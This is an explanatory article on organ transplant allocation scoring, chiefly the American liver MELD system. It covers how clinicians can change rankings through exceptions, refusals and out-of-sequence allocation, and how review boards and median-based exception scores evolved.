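# Clinician overrides and exceptions in organ transplant scoring systems

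## How donor organs are ranked and where people can intervene

Organ allocation is the process of deciding which waiting patient receives an organ from someone who has died. Far more people need a liver, heart, lung or kidney than there are donors, so transplant systems keep waiting lists and order them by rule. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany a computer does the ordering, from medical data that doctors and laboratories supply. It produces a match run, the ranked list of compatible patients for one particular donor organ. American surgeons carried out 49,064 transplants in 2025, living donors included, according to UNOS's *How we match organs*. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, is the non-profit organisation behind the American matching computer.)

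The match run sets the order in which patients get offers. People supply the data, choose the treatments, answer the offers and write the rules, and at each point they can change who gets the organ. An override is any decision by a person that sets aside the rank a score or rule would give a patient. Some overrides are routine and have their own forms and committees, while others break the rules.

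### One liver, from donor hospital to operating room

Suppose an adult in an American hospital has suffered a fatal stroke. The hospital notifies its organ procurement organization (OPO), which recovers organs in that area and offers them to transplant centers. According to LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025), an OPO's account of its own work, staff confirm that the donor had registered or that the family consents, and then run tests to find out which organs a surgeon could use. They enter the results into the computer system of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes national allocation policy.

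The computer removes every patient whose size or blood type rules out this donor and ranks the rest, sometimes thousands of people. Under the OPTN (2024) policy text that took effect on October 31, 2024, the OPO must offer the organ to patients in the order listed. For a liver, the initial offer must come from a match run less than eight hours old, presumably because the sickest patients' scores change from day to day.

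The offer goes to the patient's transplant team. The center has one hour from the first notification to enter a refusal or a "provisional yes". Once the organ procurement organization (OPO) has supplied the full donor record, the center whose patient is ranked first has an hour to give a definite answer. If that center refuses, the next center with a provisional yes has 30 minutes to answer after learning that its patient is now first. If a center misses its deadline, the OPO may go on to the next patient.

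The transplanting surgeon is responsible for judging whether the organ is medically suitable for the patient. An unconditional acceptance binds both the center and the OPO unless they agree to allocate the organ differently. The donor information available at that stage need not include the organ's anatomy or what the recovery team finds. A liver that seemed suitable can turn out to be fatty or scarred, and the surgeon may then turn it down. OPOs prepare for this by making backup offers, which centers accept in advance for lower-ranked patients but may still refuse later for medical or logistical reasons.

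When the liver reaches the hospital, staff check the donor's identification number and the organ type on the label before opening the container. If surgery will begin before the organ arrives, two licensed professionals must first verify the recipient's identity and the expected donor, organ and blood type, normally before anesthesia.

### The institutions behind the list

OPTN's *Management and Membership Policies* (2025) sets out the chain of authority behind American allocation rules. Under the governing statute, the National Organ Transplant Act, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation called the Final Rule. The OPTN's committees and board write the detailed policies within that regulation. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the same department, oversees the OPTN. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services regulates the OPOs,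 as UNOS explains in its guide to these roles. OPOs and transplant programs must be OPTN members to take part.

Federal oversight has recently become more direct. HRSA ordered the OPTN to pause development of new scores like the one it had introduced for lungs, so that the network would first deal with organs going to patients out of order (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). The OPTN's board can also sanction members. On November 6, 2026, it declared Network for Hope, an OPO serving Kentucky, a Member Not in Good Standing (HRSA, *Strengthening organ donation and procurement safety*).

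In Britain, one public body, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), does most of the work of both the OPTN and the OPOs. Its duty office, Hub Operations, takes reports of potential donors by telephone, generates the offering sequence and makes the offers. Centres have 45 minutes to answer, according to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). Most livers from adult donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria go to a named patient if no one in a more urgent category takes them. Livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped go to the transplant centre whose zone the donor was in, and that centre still chooses the patient.

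Germany belongs to Eurotransplant, a foundation in Leiden in the Netherlands that ranks patients for eight countries. The German Medical Association writes the German rules, and a separate foundation, the Deutsche Stiftung Organtransplantation (DSO), coordinates organ recovery.

| Task | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate donation and recovery | OPO | NHSBT nurses and retrieval teams | DSO |
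| Rank the patients | OPTN computer system | NHSBT Hub Operations | Eurotransplant |
| Make the offers | OPO | NHSBT Hub Operations | Eurotransplant |
| Accept or refuse | Transplant center | Transplant centre | Transplant center |
| Write the liver rules | OPTN committees and board | NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group | German Medical Association |
| Oversee compliance | OPTN and HRSA | NHSBT | Joint commissions of doctors, hospitals and insurers |

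### Why formulas replaced judgment and the clock

In the late 1990s, the American liver list grouped patients into a few broad categories of urgency and ranked them by waiting time within each. The category depended partly on whether the patient was in intensive care and on signs that doctors had to judge, such as how much fluid had collected in the abdomen or how confused the patient had become, so two doctors could place the same patient in different categories. Waiting time was counted from when a doctor put the patient on the list, which made it a poor guide to how soon that patient would die. Someone with stable disease who was listed early could rank ahead of someone whose condition was worsening fast. The Final Rule therefore required objective medical criteria and a smaller role for waiting time.

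In February 2002 the OPTN switched to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that estimates the risk of death without a transplant, over a horizon of about 90 days. It uses three blood tests. Bilirubin reflects liver damage, the INR (international normalized ratio) measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work. The original formula is

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

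where ln is the natural logarithm and both bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per deciliter. Any value below 1.0 counts as 1.0, so that no term goes negative, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0. The result, rounded, runs from 6 to 40.

A patient with bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.8 and creatinine of 1.5 has a MELD score of 21. Bilirubin contributes 3.78 × 1.099, or 4.15 points, the INR contributes 11.2 × 0.588, or 6.58, and creatinine contributes 9.57 × 0.405, or 3.88. Adding the constant brings the total to 21.04, which rounds to 21. Because the formula uses logarithms, the score depends on proportional changes in each value. Doubling the INR adds 7.8 points whatever the starting value, doubling creatinine adds 6.6, and doubling bilirubin adds only 2.6. If this patient's creatinine rose to 3.0, the score would rise to 28.

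W. Ray Kim, a liver specialist who worked on the score, told Medical Xpress (2022) that MELD "really shuffled the waiting list" and reduced deaths on it. Its main appeal was that anyone with the same three laboratory results would compute the same number. Relying on those three tests is also its main weakness, because a patient can be in danger for reasons none of them detect, with a small liver cancer being the standard example. Exceptions exist largely for patients like these.

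A liver patient's rank depends on distance from the donor hospital as well as on the score. Livers are allocated by "acuity circles" around the donor hospital, a change that Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect* dates to February 4, 2020. For most adult donors, the most urgent patients, Status 1A and 1B, come first. The computer then goes through bands of MELD scores (37 and over, 33 to 36, 29 to 32, 15 to 28), working outward within each band through circles of 150, 250 and 500 nautical miles. A patient with a MELD of 21 near the donor hospital therefore ranks ahead of one with a MELD of 27 at 300 nautical miles, but behind one with a MELD of 30 at 480.

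The OPTN has rewritten the formula twice, first adding sodium in 2016. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect on July 13, 2023, according to HRSA's *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect*. As the OPTN explained to transplant programs, it gives women 1.33 extra points, adds albumin (a protein the liver makes), re-estimates the weight on every test and lowers the ceiling on creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0. It also contains interaction terms, between bilirubin and sodium and between albumin and creatinine, so the effect of one result depends on another. The extra points for women address a flaw that dated from 2002. Women on average have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, so a woman with the same kidney function as a man tended to get a lower score and wait longer.

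The lung allocation score, introduced in May 2005, combined the number of days a patient could expect to live in the next year without a transplant with the number expected in the first year after one. But patients were still sorted into 36 classes by distance and blood type before the score was applied. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how a much sicker patient with a compatible blood type 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of a patient with an identical blood type at 249.

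The Composite Allocation Score (CAS), in use since March 9, 2023, removed those boundaries by adding weighted points into one total. The points cover expected survival on the waiting list, expected survival after transplant, biological traits that make a patient hard to match, access for children and former living donors, and the efficiency of placing the organ. Efficiency originally carried 10% of the available points and now carries 15%.

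Kidney allocation, which took its present form in December 2014, gives little weight to urgency because dialysis can keep most kidney patients alive for years. Most of the points come from waiting time, which is counted from the start of dialysis for patients who began it before listing. Patients whose immune systems would reject most donors get extra points. The best kidneys go first to the adults with the longest predicted survival after transplant, as estimated by a separate score. Since October 2018, active adult heart candidates have been assigned one of six statuses rather than a continuous score. A candidate's status depends heavily on the devices and drugs keeping them alive.

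Britain adopted its own liver formula in 2018. For each liver offered, the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) estimates how much longer each patient can expect to live over the next five years with that liver than without it, and ranks the patient with the largest gain first. The score uses 16 facts about the recipient and 6 about the donor, so the order of patients can change with every donor, unlike an American patient's MELD score, which does not depend on the donor.

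### Where a person can change the result

People can first influence a score when someone at the transplant center reports the patient data used to calculate it. If a coordinator entered an INR of 2.1 for the patient above instead of 1.8, the original formula would return 23 instead of 21. The effect on the list would be the same whether the error was accidental or deliberate, but reporting untrue data to raise a patient's priority is falsification.

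Treatment can change a patient's rank without anyone entering false data. Under the original MELD rules, a patient who had received dialysis twice in the past week was treated as having a creatinine of 4.0. For the same patient, that would raise the score from 21 to 30. Starting dialysis because the kidneys have failed is ordinary medicine, and the higher score is correct. Gaming means choosing treatment, timing or wording in order to raise priority, without making a false statement. The two can look identical to an outside observer, and the problem is worst for hearts, where treatment largely determines the tier.

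A center may also openly request more priority for a patient through an exception, which is a score or status the system grants because the ordinary criteria are thought to misjudge the patient's need. For a standard exception, policy lists the conditions and the score in advance. For a nonstandard exception, the center argues the case in writing and a review board of transplant clinicians votes on it. In the American liver system, most exception scores are based on the median MELD at transplant, the middle score of recent recipients in the area.

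Once offers begin, the power to refuse them matters most. Much refusal happens before a donor is available, through filters that stop a patient from getting offers from certain donors. The surgeon must state an acceptable donor weight for each liver candidate, and a kidney program must set minimum criteria for most organs from more than 250 nautical miles away. Kidneys in the lowest-quality group, those with a donor profile index above 85%, go only to patients who have consented in writing to such offers.

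An OPO or a center can also depart from the match run. When policy does not provide for the departure, offering or placing the organ this way is called allocation out of sequence (AOOS). *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes AOOS as a practice for exceptional cases, to speed up placement. OPOs use "bypass codes" to record why they passed over a patient. In a notice on the website of The Alliance, an organ donation group, OPOs are asked to use these codes only with justification. Policy does provide for some departures. A hospital may transplant a patient who was not on the match run, for example if the donor's family directed the gift to that person or the organ would otherwise go to waste, provided it documents the reason and verifies that donor and recipient match. NHSBT leaves one such decision almost entirely to the surgeons.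 A centre that wants a liver for a super-urgent patient who is not next in line must talk to the surgeons at the centres ahead of it and report the outcome to Hub Operations, which will not monitor the arrangement or organise any repayment.

The last way to change the order is to change the formula, which affects everyone at once. HRSA's *Policies* lists more than fifty updates between 2021 and late 2025, though many concern safety or record-keeping rather than rank. The weights in a formula are also choices. When Miller and Alcorn reported on the design of the lung score, an analysis of the rules then in force had found that proximity effectively made up 81% of a patient's priority for an adult donor's lungs, and medical priority 10%. The 196 people who took part in a ranking exercise instead put children, survival and hard-to-match biology near the top. The OPTN board passed the increase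 in the weight on efficiency as an emergency measure on November 20, 2025, by 30 votes to 2, even though its lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score then.

### Refusing an organ and raising a rank

Refusing an offer and raising a patient's score both change who gets a liver, but they affect different people. If patients A to D are ranked in that order and A's surgeon declines the liver, it passes to B, and nobody below A is worse off. A keeps the same score and stays on the list for the next donor. The surgeon uses ordinary clinical discretion to weigh the organ's risks to their own patient against the risk of waiting, and no committee needs to approve the decision.

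Suppose D's center obtains a higher score that moves D to the top. A, B and C each drop a place, and if there is only one liver that day, A does not get it. Their doctors had no part in the decision and often will not know about it. The higher score also applies to later match runs for as long as it lasts, so it affects the allocation of more than one organ. This is why exceptions require written justifications and votes. The review board has to judge D's need on behalf of the other patients, who have no one representing them in the decision.

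Refusals also harm others, which makes the contrast less sharp. Each one can use up part of an hour while the organ deteriorates, and a long run of them tempts an OPO to abandon the list and look for a center that will accept the organ. A surgeon who is too selective may also leave a patient to die waiting for a better liver.

An "open offer" combines refusing an organ for one patient with moving another patient up. A transplant program accepts the organ for one candidate, then gives it to a backup candidate instead. The program is allowed to refuse the organ for the first patient, but if patients at other centers ranked between the two on the match run, the organ skips all of them. HRSA (2025) wrote to the OPTN's president about open offers on December 2, 2025, after the OPO Mid-America Transplant had reported the practice that October. British rules for named-patient offers prevent it by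 letting a center accept the liver only for the patient named in the offer.

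## How liver exception scores were set

Hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC), the most common cancer that starts in the liver, can grow for months in someone whose liver still works well. A patient with bilirubin of 1.2, an INR of 1.1 and creatinine of 0.9 has an original MELD score of 8, barely above the minimum of 6. The patient would rarely get a liver offer if ranked on that score alone.

A patient with HCC may lose the chance of a transplant if the tumors outgrow the limit, even while the blood tests stay the same. The OPTN therefore had to set a score for HCC by means other than blood tests. Surgeons limit the size and number of tumors because the cancer returns more often after a transplant when the tumors are larger or more numerous. The standard exception covers stage T2, which means one tumor of 2 to 5 centimeters, or two or three tumors no larger than 3 centimeters each.

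Several rarer conditions raise the same difficulty. OPTN's *Proposal to Standardize MELD/PELD Exception Criteria and Scores* covered six of them, including hepatopulmonary syndrome, in which liver disease widens blood vessels in the lungs and leaves the patient short of oxygen. Ward (2025), in *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance (NLRB)*, counted nine diagnoses with standard exceptions and described others that need a nonstandard one. One of these is hepatic hydrothorax, in which fluid collects around the lungs. Centers had to show that doctors were draining more than a liter of it every week. But HCC accounted for 69% of first-time exception requests between February 2020 and February 2022, according to Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*.

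### Points for a growing tumor

When MELD took effect in February 2002, the OPTN gave patients with a T2 tumor 29 points and patients with a single smaller tumor (stage T1) 24. The designers had set each score so that its risk of death matched the estimated risk that a tumor would grow past the limit. Their estimates were too high. HCC patients began getting livers much faster than patients whose scores came from blood tests, and pathologists who examined the removed livers sometimes found no cancer at all, particularly in patients listed with T1 tumors. The OPTN cut the scores to 24 for T2 and 20 for T1 in 2003, stopped giving points for T1 tumors in 2004, and lowered the T2 score to 22 in 2005.

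These cuts did not end the "elevator," the scheduled rise in an HCC patient's score. As long as the tumor stayed within the limit, the score rose every three months by enough points to represent another ten percentage points of risk. From 2005, it started at 22 and rose to 25 after three months and 28 after six. The designers wanted the increases to reflect the growing chance that a tumor would spread, but patients received them whether or not the tumor had grown. Patients ranked on blood tests had no scheduled increases, and their scores could fall if their condition improved slightly.

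Exceptions became more common under these rules. Massie, Caffo and colleagues found in *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* that 15.5% of candidates received an HCC exception in 2008, and that the rate had grown by about 9% a year since 2002. Exceptions for other conditions nearly doubled, from 7.0% to 13.5%. Even after the 2005 cut, HCC patients had 65% higher odds of a transplant and less than half the odds of dying on the list, compared with patients without exceptions who had equivalent priority at listing.

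In October 2015 the OPTN made HCC patients wait six months for their extra points and capped their scores at 34. Heimbach, Hirose and colleagues (2017) noted in *MELD Exception Score* that the score after the wait was 28. Patients would have had the same score after six months under the old schedule, so the delay removed the early advantage without lowering later scores. It also gave doctors time to identify fast-growing tumors, which are more likely to return after a transplant. The cap kept HCC patients just below 35, the score at which a 2013 rule gave patients priority for livers from across a whole region.

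### Whether exceptions pushed everyone's score up

By then many transplant doctors were worried about "MELD inflation", a rise in the score patients needed to get a liver. *Excess mortality on the liver transplant waiting list* (Northup, Intagliata and colleagues, 2015) linked the term to the unintended consequences of allocation policy.

Exceptions could cause inflation through competition for livers. If an area has ten livers a month and three go to patients with exceptions, seven remain for everyone else. Those patients must, on average, get sicker before they receive a liver. Their doctors then have more reason to request exceptions, and each one granted increases competition for the remaining livers.

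Schladt, Snyder and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation with national registry data in *Is Percentage Exception at Transplant a Driver of MELD Inflation?* From 2006 to 2015, the share of recipients with exceptions and the median MELD at transplant rose almost in step, with a squared correlation of 0.95. Any two quantities that rise steadily for a decade will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence that exceptions raised the median. The 2015 delay offered a better test because it cut the number of exceptions abruptly. Exceptions for T2 tumors fell from 14.74% of transplants in 2015 to 9.42% in 2016. If exceptions had been driving the median up, it should have dropped as well.

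Schladt and colleagues found no association between the two in 2016 and 2017. The national median was the same in 2017 as in 2013, though it rose in six of the eleven OPTN regions and fell in two. They suggested that better care before transplant was a more likely cause of inflation. Among waiting patients with a MELD of 35 or more, the death rate fell from 643.5 per 100 patient-years in 2006 to 339.8 in 2016, so more very sick people were surviving long enough to receive a liver.

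This test has two weaknesses. It covers only two years, which is too short to show much of a trend. The OPTN also added sodium to the MELD formula in 2016, just as the number of exceptions fell. The new formula raised many patients' scores, which could have hidden a drop in the median. Exceptions were probably not the only cause of inflation, but the poster's results do not rule them out as a cause.

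### Three points below the median

In January 2017, before the question was settled, the OPTN published its *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board* (2017). It proposed replacing scheduled increases in exception scores with a score that changes only when other patients' scores change. The board approved the plan that June. Its president, Stuart Sweet, said in a UNOS announcement that the new system would "balance the priority between exception candidates and those with standard scores."

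Heimbach and colleagues had simulated replacing the rising exception score with a fixed one, set at various distances below the local median, using data on patients and donors from 2007 to 2011. When the fixed score was three or five points below the median, patients with scores of 29 to 34 got more transplants. Every version helped patients with scores of 35 or above. Patients with exceptions got fewer transplants, but still at a higher rate than patients without exceptions. The national median fell along with the exception scores, and the model projected no change in deaths after transplant. Such a simulation cannot account for how centers will change their requests once the rules change, but the results gave the OPTN a reason to expect that lower exception scores would ease score inflation without harming recipients.

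The new rule took effect on May 14, 2019. An adult with a T2 tumor is still ranked on blood tests for about six months. The patient gets an exception score of 6 for the initial request and the first 90-day extension, but the match run uses the blood-test score ("lab score") whenever that is higher. From the second extension on, the patient's score is three points below the median, according to OPTN's *Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* (2020). Children with HCC get 40 points without a delay.

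The center must renew the exception every 90 days by sending in a new scan and the patient's level of alpha-fetoprotein, a protein that many liver cancers release into the blood. Since September 2020, the computer has renewed it automatically unless the tumors have grown past T2, surgeons have removed them, the protein has crossed a set threshold or the center wants a different score. As a tumor grows, the patient needs a transplant more urgently, but the exception becomes harder to keep because a transplant is less likely to cure the cancer once the tumor passes a certain size.

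Suppose a donor hospital has a median of 28. An HCC patient who has completed the six months appears on its match run with a score of 25. In the table, that patient is listed among five others who have lab scores, all of them adults with the donor's blood type.

| Place on the match run | Type of score | Score | Distance from donor hospital (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab | 29 | 400 |
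| 2 | Lab | 27 | 60 |
| 3 | Lab | 25 | 120 |
| 4 | HCC exception | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | Lab | 24 | 20 |
| 6 | Lab | 28 | 200 |

The patient 400 miles away comes first because a score of 29 belongs to a higher band. The patient in last place has a higher score than the HCC patient but is outside the first 150-mile circle. The two patients with scores of 25 are tied, and the OPTN breaks ties by ranking lab scores ahead of exception scores. It introduced this rule in 2022 with *Calculate Median MELD at Transplant around the Donor Hospital*. A child with a score of 25 and the same blood type would rank ahead of both.

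If the median rose to 29, the HCC patient would have 26 points and move up to third. At a median of 32, the patient would have 29 points, enter the higher band and move to the top of this list, ahead of the other patient with 29 because of the shorter distance. Both increases could happen without any change in the tumor. Three points below a median of 17 would be 14, and patients across the whole country with scores of 15 or more would then get offers before the HCC patient. OPTN's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the reason that no such exception score can go below 15.

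### A median that includes exceptions

The new rule is circular because exception scores depend on the median score of recent recipients, including those who had exceptions. When the OPTN calculates the median, it leaves out Status 1 patients and people who received a liver from a living donor, from a donor whose circulation had stopped, or from a hospital more than 500 nautical miles away.

If nine recipients have lab scores of 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 and 36, their median is 28. Adding two exception patients whose scores had risen to 31 under the old elevator raises the median to 30. If those two patients had 25 instead, three points below the original median, the median of all eleven would be 26. At the next update, new exception patients would get 23, and the median would stay at 26. The offset of minus three works against inflation because exception scores below the median pull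 it down instead of up.

Excluding exception recipients from the median would remove the circularity entirely. But in this example it would return the median to 28 and raise exception patients' scores from 23 to 25 points. The example also ignores competition for livers. Two livers went to patients with exceptions, and the patients who would otherwise have received them are still waiting and may be getting sicker. Lowering exception scores reduces that effect only if fewer livers go to exception patients as a result.

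The OPTN also slows the feedback by updating the medians only twice a year, using data from a past year of transplants. A sudden rise in exceptions therefore takes months to affect the reference score. OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) announced one of these updates.

The circularity is much stronger for children under 12, whose exception scores are set relative to the national median of a separate score, the Pediatric End-Stage Liver Disease (PELD) score. Between June 2020 and June 2022, 372 children under 12 received a liver from a deceased donor based on a score rather than Status 1, and 233 of them had an exception (Schumacher, 2025, *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*). Because most of these children had exceptions, the recipient with the median score very likely had one.

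The median lab score was 20 for recipients under 3 and 8 for those aged 3 to 11, while the median exception score in both groups was 35. The national reference score was also 35 for most of that time, so it seems to have largely reflected earlier exceptions. It nevertheless fell to 33 in March 2023 and to 31 in September 2024, and it stayed at 31 in the March 2026 update.

### Changing the area behind the median

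The median also has to be calculated over a defined area, which the OPTN has changed three times. At first it used transplants at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the patient's own center. A legal challenge then forced the OPTN to suspend the distance-based allocation system it had launched alongside the new exception scores. Ten days after adopting the first area, at 10:15 p.m. on May 24, 2019, it switched to the center's donation service area, the territory of a single OPO (Transplant Living, *NRLB update*, 2019). The OPTN returned to the 250-nautical-mile circle in February 2020, when distance-based allocation resumed.

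When the OPTN drew circles around transplant centers, two nearby centers could have medians of 30 and 29, so their HCC patients would compete for the same liver with scores of 27 and 26 despite having the same need. Since June 28, 2022, the OPTN has drawn the circle around the donor hospital instead, with a radius of 150 nautical miles. If the circle contains fewer than two active liver programs or fewer than ten qualifying transplants in a year, the OPTN widens it in steps of 50 miles. All patients on the same match run who have an exception three points below the median now have the same score.

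The drawback is that these patients no longer have a fixed score, and nobody knows their score until a donor appears. The same person gets 22 on a match run from a hospital with a median of 25, but 27 if the median is 30. Because exception patients could no longer accumulate time at a particular score, the OPTN began breaking ties between them by time since their first approved exception.

Schumacher compared the two years on either side of the change. The medians that applied to adults transplanted with HCC exceptions became more uniform. Their middle half shifted from 27–30 to 29–31, and their midpoint rose from 29 to 30. The midpoint of these recipients' own scores also rose, from 26 to 27, while the midpoint for recipients without exceptions stayed at 29. Because the area changed at the same time, the one-point rise is poor evidence of renewed inflation.

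### Fewer livers go to patients with exceptions

The share of livers going to patients with exceptions dropped sharply after 2019. The table's figures come from Foutz for the first two periods and Schumacher for the third. They cover patients of all ages who received a liver alone from a deceased donor.

| Recipients | May 2017 to May 2019 | February 2020 to February 2022 | June 2022 to June 2024 |
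|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 67.2% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| HCC exception | 18.2% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Other exception | 14.7% | 6.0% | 5.6% |

About one recipient in three had an exception before the change, and fewer than one in five did by 2022. The number of people who received a liver with an exception fell by 1,774 from the first period to the second, while the number who received one without an exception grew by 2,779. The share without exceptions rose in all eleven regions, which suggests that the national result was not due to a few unusual regions.

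Median scores at transplant moved in the direction the designers wanted. They fell from 28 to 26 for recipients with HCC exceptions and from 30 to 27 for those with other exceptions, and rose from 29 to 30 for those with none. Foutz, Noreen and colleagues (2022) concluded in *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* that the new system had let sicker patients without exceptions receive more of the livers.

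However, the monitoring reports cannot separate the effect of the lower scores from the effects of other changes around the same time. The OPTN replaced its regional review boards with a national one in 2019, and the national board denied more first requests. Acuity circles took effect in February 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic began a month later.

A change in the request forms may also explain part of the drop in non-HCC exceptions. Foutz said that centers once had to file many HCC requests under "other specify", including some to skip the six-month delay for administrative reasons. The new forms let them choose HCC. But HCC exceptions fell too, when relabeling alone should have made them rise.

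The share of waiting list registrations with an exception has changed less since then. It dipped after May 2019, and the adult share then rose slightly after February 2020. At the end of June 2020, HCC exceptions made up 14.1% of registrations and other exceptions 3.4%. Four years later, the figures were 15.4% and 3.6%. The list shrank from 12,607 registrations to 9,660 over those four years, so the number of patients with HCC exceptions fell even though their share rose.

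Small differences in the offset still matter to patients with rare diseases. In polycystic liver disease, cysts can enlarge the liver enormously while it goes on working, so lab scores stay low. Before July 2022 the guidance recommended no particular score, and centers typically asked for three points below the median. The OPTN then recommended the median itself. Over the next two years 71 patients with the disease received transplants, up from 39 in the two years before, and the share who had exceptions rose from 59% to 83%. Liver transplants overall grew by 17%. The numbers are small, but the three extra points seem to have helped more of these patients get transplants.

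Most other nonstandard exceptions still had no recommended score. At the start of 2025, the adult guidance gave one for only five diagnoses, and patients with the same disease could receive quite different scores. Ward set out a plan to recommend three points below the median for the remaining conditions, or the median for severe cases. For example, a patient with heart failure from abnormal blood vessels in the liver would ordinarily get the lower score, but would get the median if the complications were severe and persistent. The OPTN's board approved the revised guidance on June 9, 2025, according to OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance* (2025). The guidance took effect on July 1, though reviewers may still approve a different score.

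## How review boards and appeals worked

Surgeons and liver specialists at other transplant centers vote on American liver exceptions. They serve on the National Liver Review Board, which is made up of two adult boards, one for cancers and one for all other diagnoses, and a pediatric board. Every active liver program may appoint a representative and an alternate to each adult board, and programs that treat children may also appoint members to the pediatric board. OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance & Further Alignment* (2025) contains the procedure in force since July 2025.

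### One request, from the form to the last appeal

Suppose an adult had a single liver tumor 9 centimeters across, and doctors have shrunk it to 4 centimeters with treatment aimed at the tumor itself. It is now within stage T2, the limit for a standard exception. For a single tumor that has shrunk into stage T2, the computer approves the request without anyone reading it only if the tumor began at 8 centimeters or less and the scans and blood tests meet the other criteria. This tumor began at 9 centimeters, so the request goes to reviewers.

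The center has to ask for a particular score and justify it in writing, explaining how the patient's condition and likely benefit from a transplant compare with those of other patients who have that score. The computer then picks five members of the cancer board at random. Each may approve the request, deny it or ask the OPTN to reassign it to another reviewer.

Under written guidance, reviewers may approve a patient whose tumor began above the 8-centimeter limit if the cancer has not spread outside the liver or into its large blood vessels and the patient's alpha-fetoprotein is no higher than 1,000. The center should take the scan at least four weeks after the last treatment. The patient still has to wait six months for the higher score. The guidance does not bind reviewers the way policy binds a center.

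Approval takes four votes out of five. Voting closes once the result is certain, so two denials can end a case before the other three reviewers have opened it. Each reviewer has seven days to vote and gets reminders after the third and fifth. If they haven't voted by the eighth day, the computer passes the case to another reviewer. The board's chair may remove anyone who misses the deadline on more than 5% of their cases in six months, and that person cannot return for three years.

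If the board denies the request, the center can read the reviewers' comments and appeal. The patient cannot appeal. The same five reviewers vote again, and approval still takes four votes, so the OPTN advises centers to answer the objections of those who voted no. After a second denial, the center can ask for a conference call with the Appeals Review Team, made up of nine board members on duty that month. The call is the first chance for a doctor from the patient's center to argue the case aloud. At least five members must join, and approval takes a majority plus one, which is four votes out of five or six out of nine. The final appeal goes to the OPTN's liver committee, where a simple majority is enough.

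The OPTN set time limits for these stages when it adopted the national board in 2017. The board has 21 days to make its first decision. The center then has 14 days to appeal, and the board has another 21 to decide the appeal. If the center is still not satisfied, it has seven days to take the case to the Appeals Review Team, which has 14 days to decide. The center then has seven more days to take the case to the committee. A case that used all the time allowed would reach the committee after 84 days. Centers have to renew an approved exception every 90 days.

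Centers also file new requests after a denial, which is quicker than appealing. A new request goes to five newly chosen reviewers, whereas an appeal returns to the reviewers who denied the original. Foutz counted 685 of these new requests in the two years from February 2020, and reviewers approved 56% of them. The OPTN prefers that centers appeal, because new requests make extra work for reviewers.

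### Eleven boards with eleven standards

Until May 2019, each of the OPTN's eleven regions ran its own liver review board. The OPTN's *Liver Regional Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2009) required only that a board include at least three physicians. Only some boards rotated seats among the region's programs. Most regions also had "regional agreements," their own criteria for approving exceptions for particular diagnoses, so a patient's chance of getting an exception depended partly on where the transplant center was.

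The best evidence of how much this mattered is in *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, by Gish, Wong and colleagues (2015). They started with 6,533 applications that centers submitted between 2005 and 2008, including appeals and renewals. They focused on conditions for which national policy set no score and left out liver cancers that fell outside the standard criteria, because regional rules already covered many of them. That left 3,161 applications for 3,060 patients, whom they followed until mid-2013.

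Regional approval rates ranged from 54.7% to 100%, the latter in Region 6. Regions may have received different kinds of cases, so comparisons within one diagnosis are more informative. Outside Region 6, regional denial rates ranged from 24% to 80% for patients whose abdomen or chest kept filling with fluid, from 6% to 49% for infections of the bile ducts or blood, and from 8% to 75% for internal bleeding.

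A denial made a transplant less likely. Among patients whose outcome was known, 82.4% of those with an approved exception received a liver, compared with 65.7% of those without one. Approved patients had about 2.45 times the odds of a transplant, a ratio that did not differ detectably between regions. If approval helps patients equally everywhere and some regions approve far more often, the boards must cause some of the regional difference in transplant rates.

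That argument assumes that the patients boards approved and denied were otherwise similar. Gish and colleagues had no measure of how sick each patient was beyond the reasons listed in the application, and two patients with "bleeding" can face very different risks. A center might also send weaker requests to a board it knew to be lenient, which would make the true differences between boards larger than they appear in the figures. Still, severity would have to differ enormously to explain denial rates of 8% and 75% for the same complaint.

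The second reason the OPTN gave for replacing the boards was wasted effort. Regional chairs were manually reviewing and approving more than 1,000 requests a year that met the written criteria. The national board introduced common guidance, automatic approval for all standard exceptions, and reviewers from across the country. Drawing reviewers nationally also makes it less likely that a reviewer has patients competing for the same livers as the patient under review.

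### More denials and faster answers

Foutz compared the last two years of the regional boards with two years of the national one. The table covers first requests and renewals, but only those that went to reviewers. Centers withdrew most of the remaining requests.

| Board | Period | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional boards | May 2017 to May 2019 | 90.0% | 4.8% |
| National, adult HCC | February 2020 to February 2022 | 87.8% | 10.5% |
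| National, other adult diagnoses | February 2020 to February 2022 | 64.3% | 33.1% |
| National, pediatrics | February 2020 to February 2022 | 71.5% | 23.7% |

These rates make the national board look somewhat stricter than it was. Once the computer approves the easy cases, reviewers are left with harder ones, so their approval rate falls even if their standards haven't changed. Automatic approvals rose from 20% to 32% of first requests and from 26% to 69% of renewals. The number of forms that went to reviewers fell by half, from 21,280 to 10,649.

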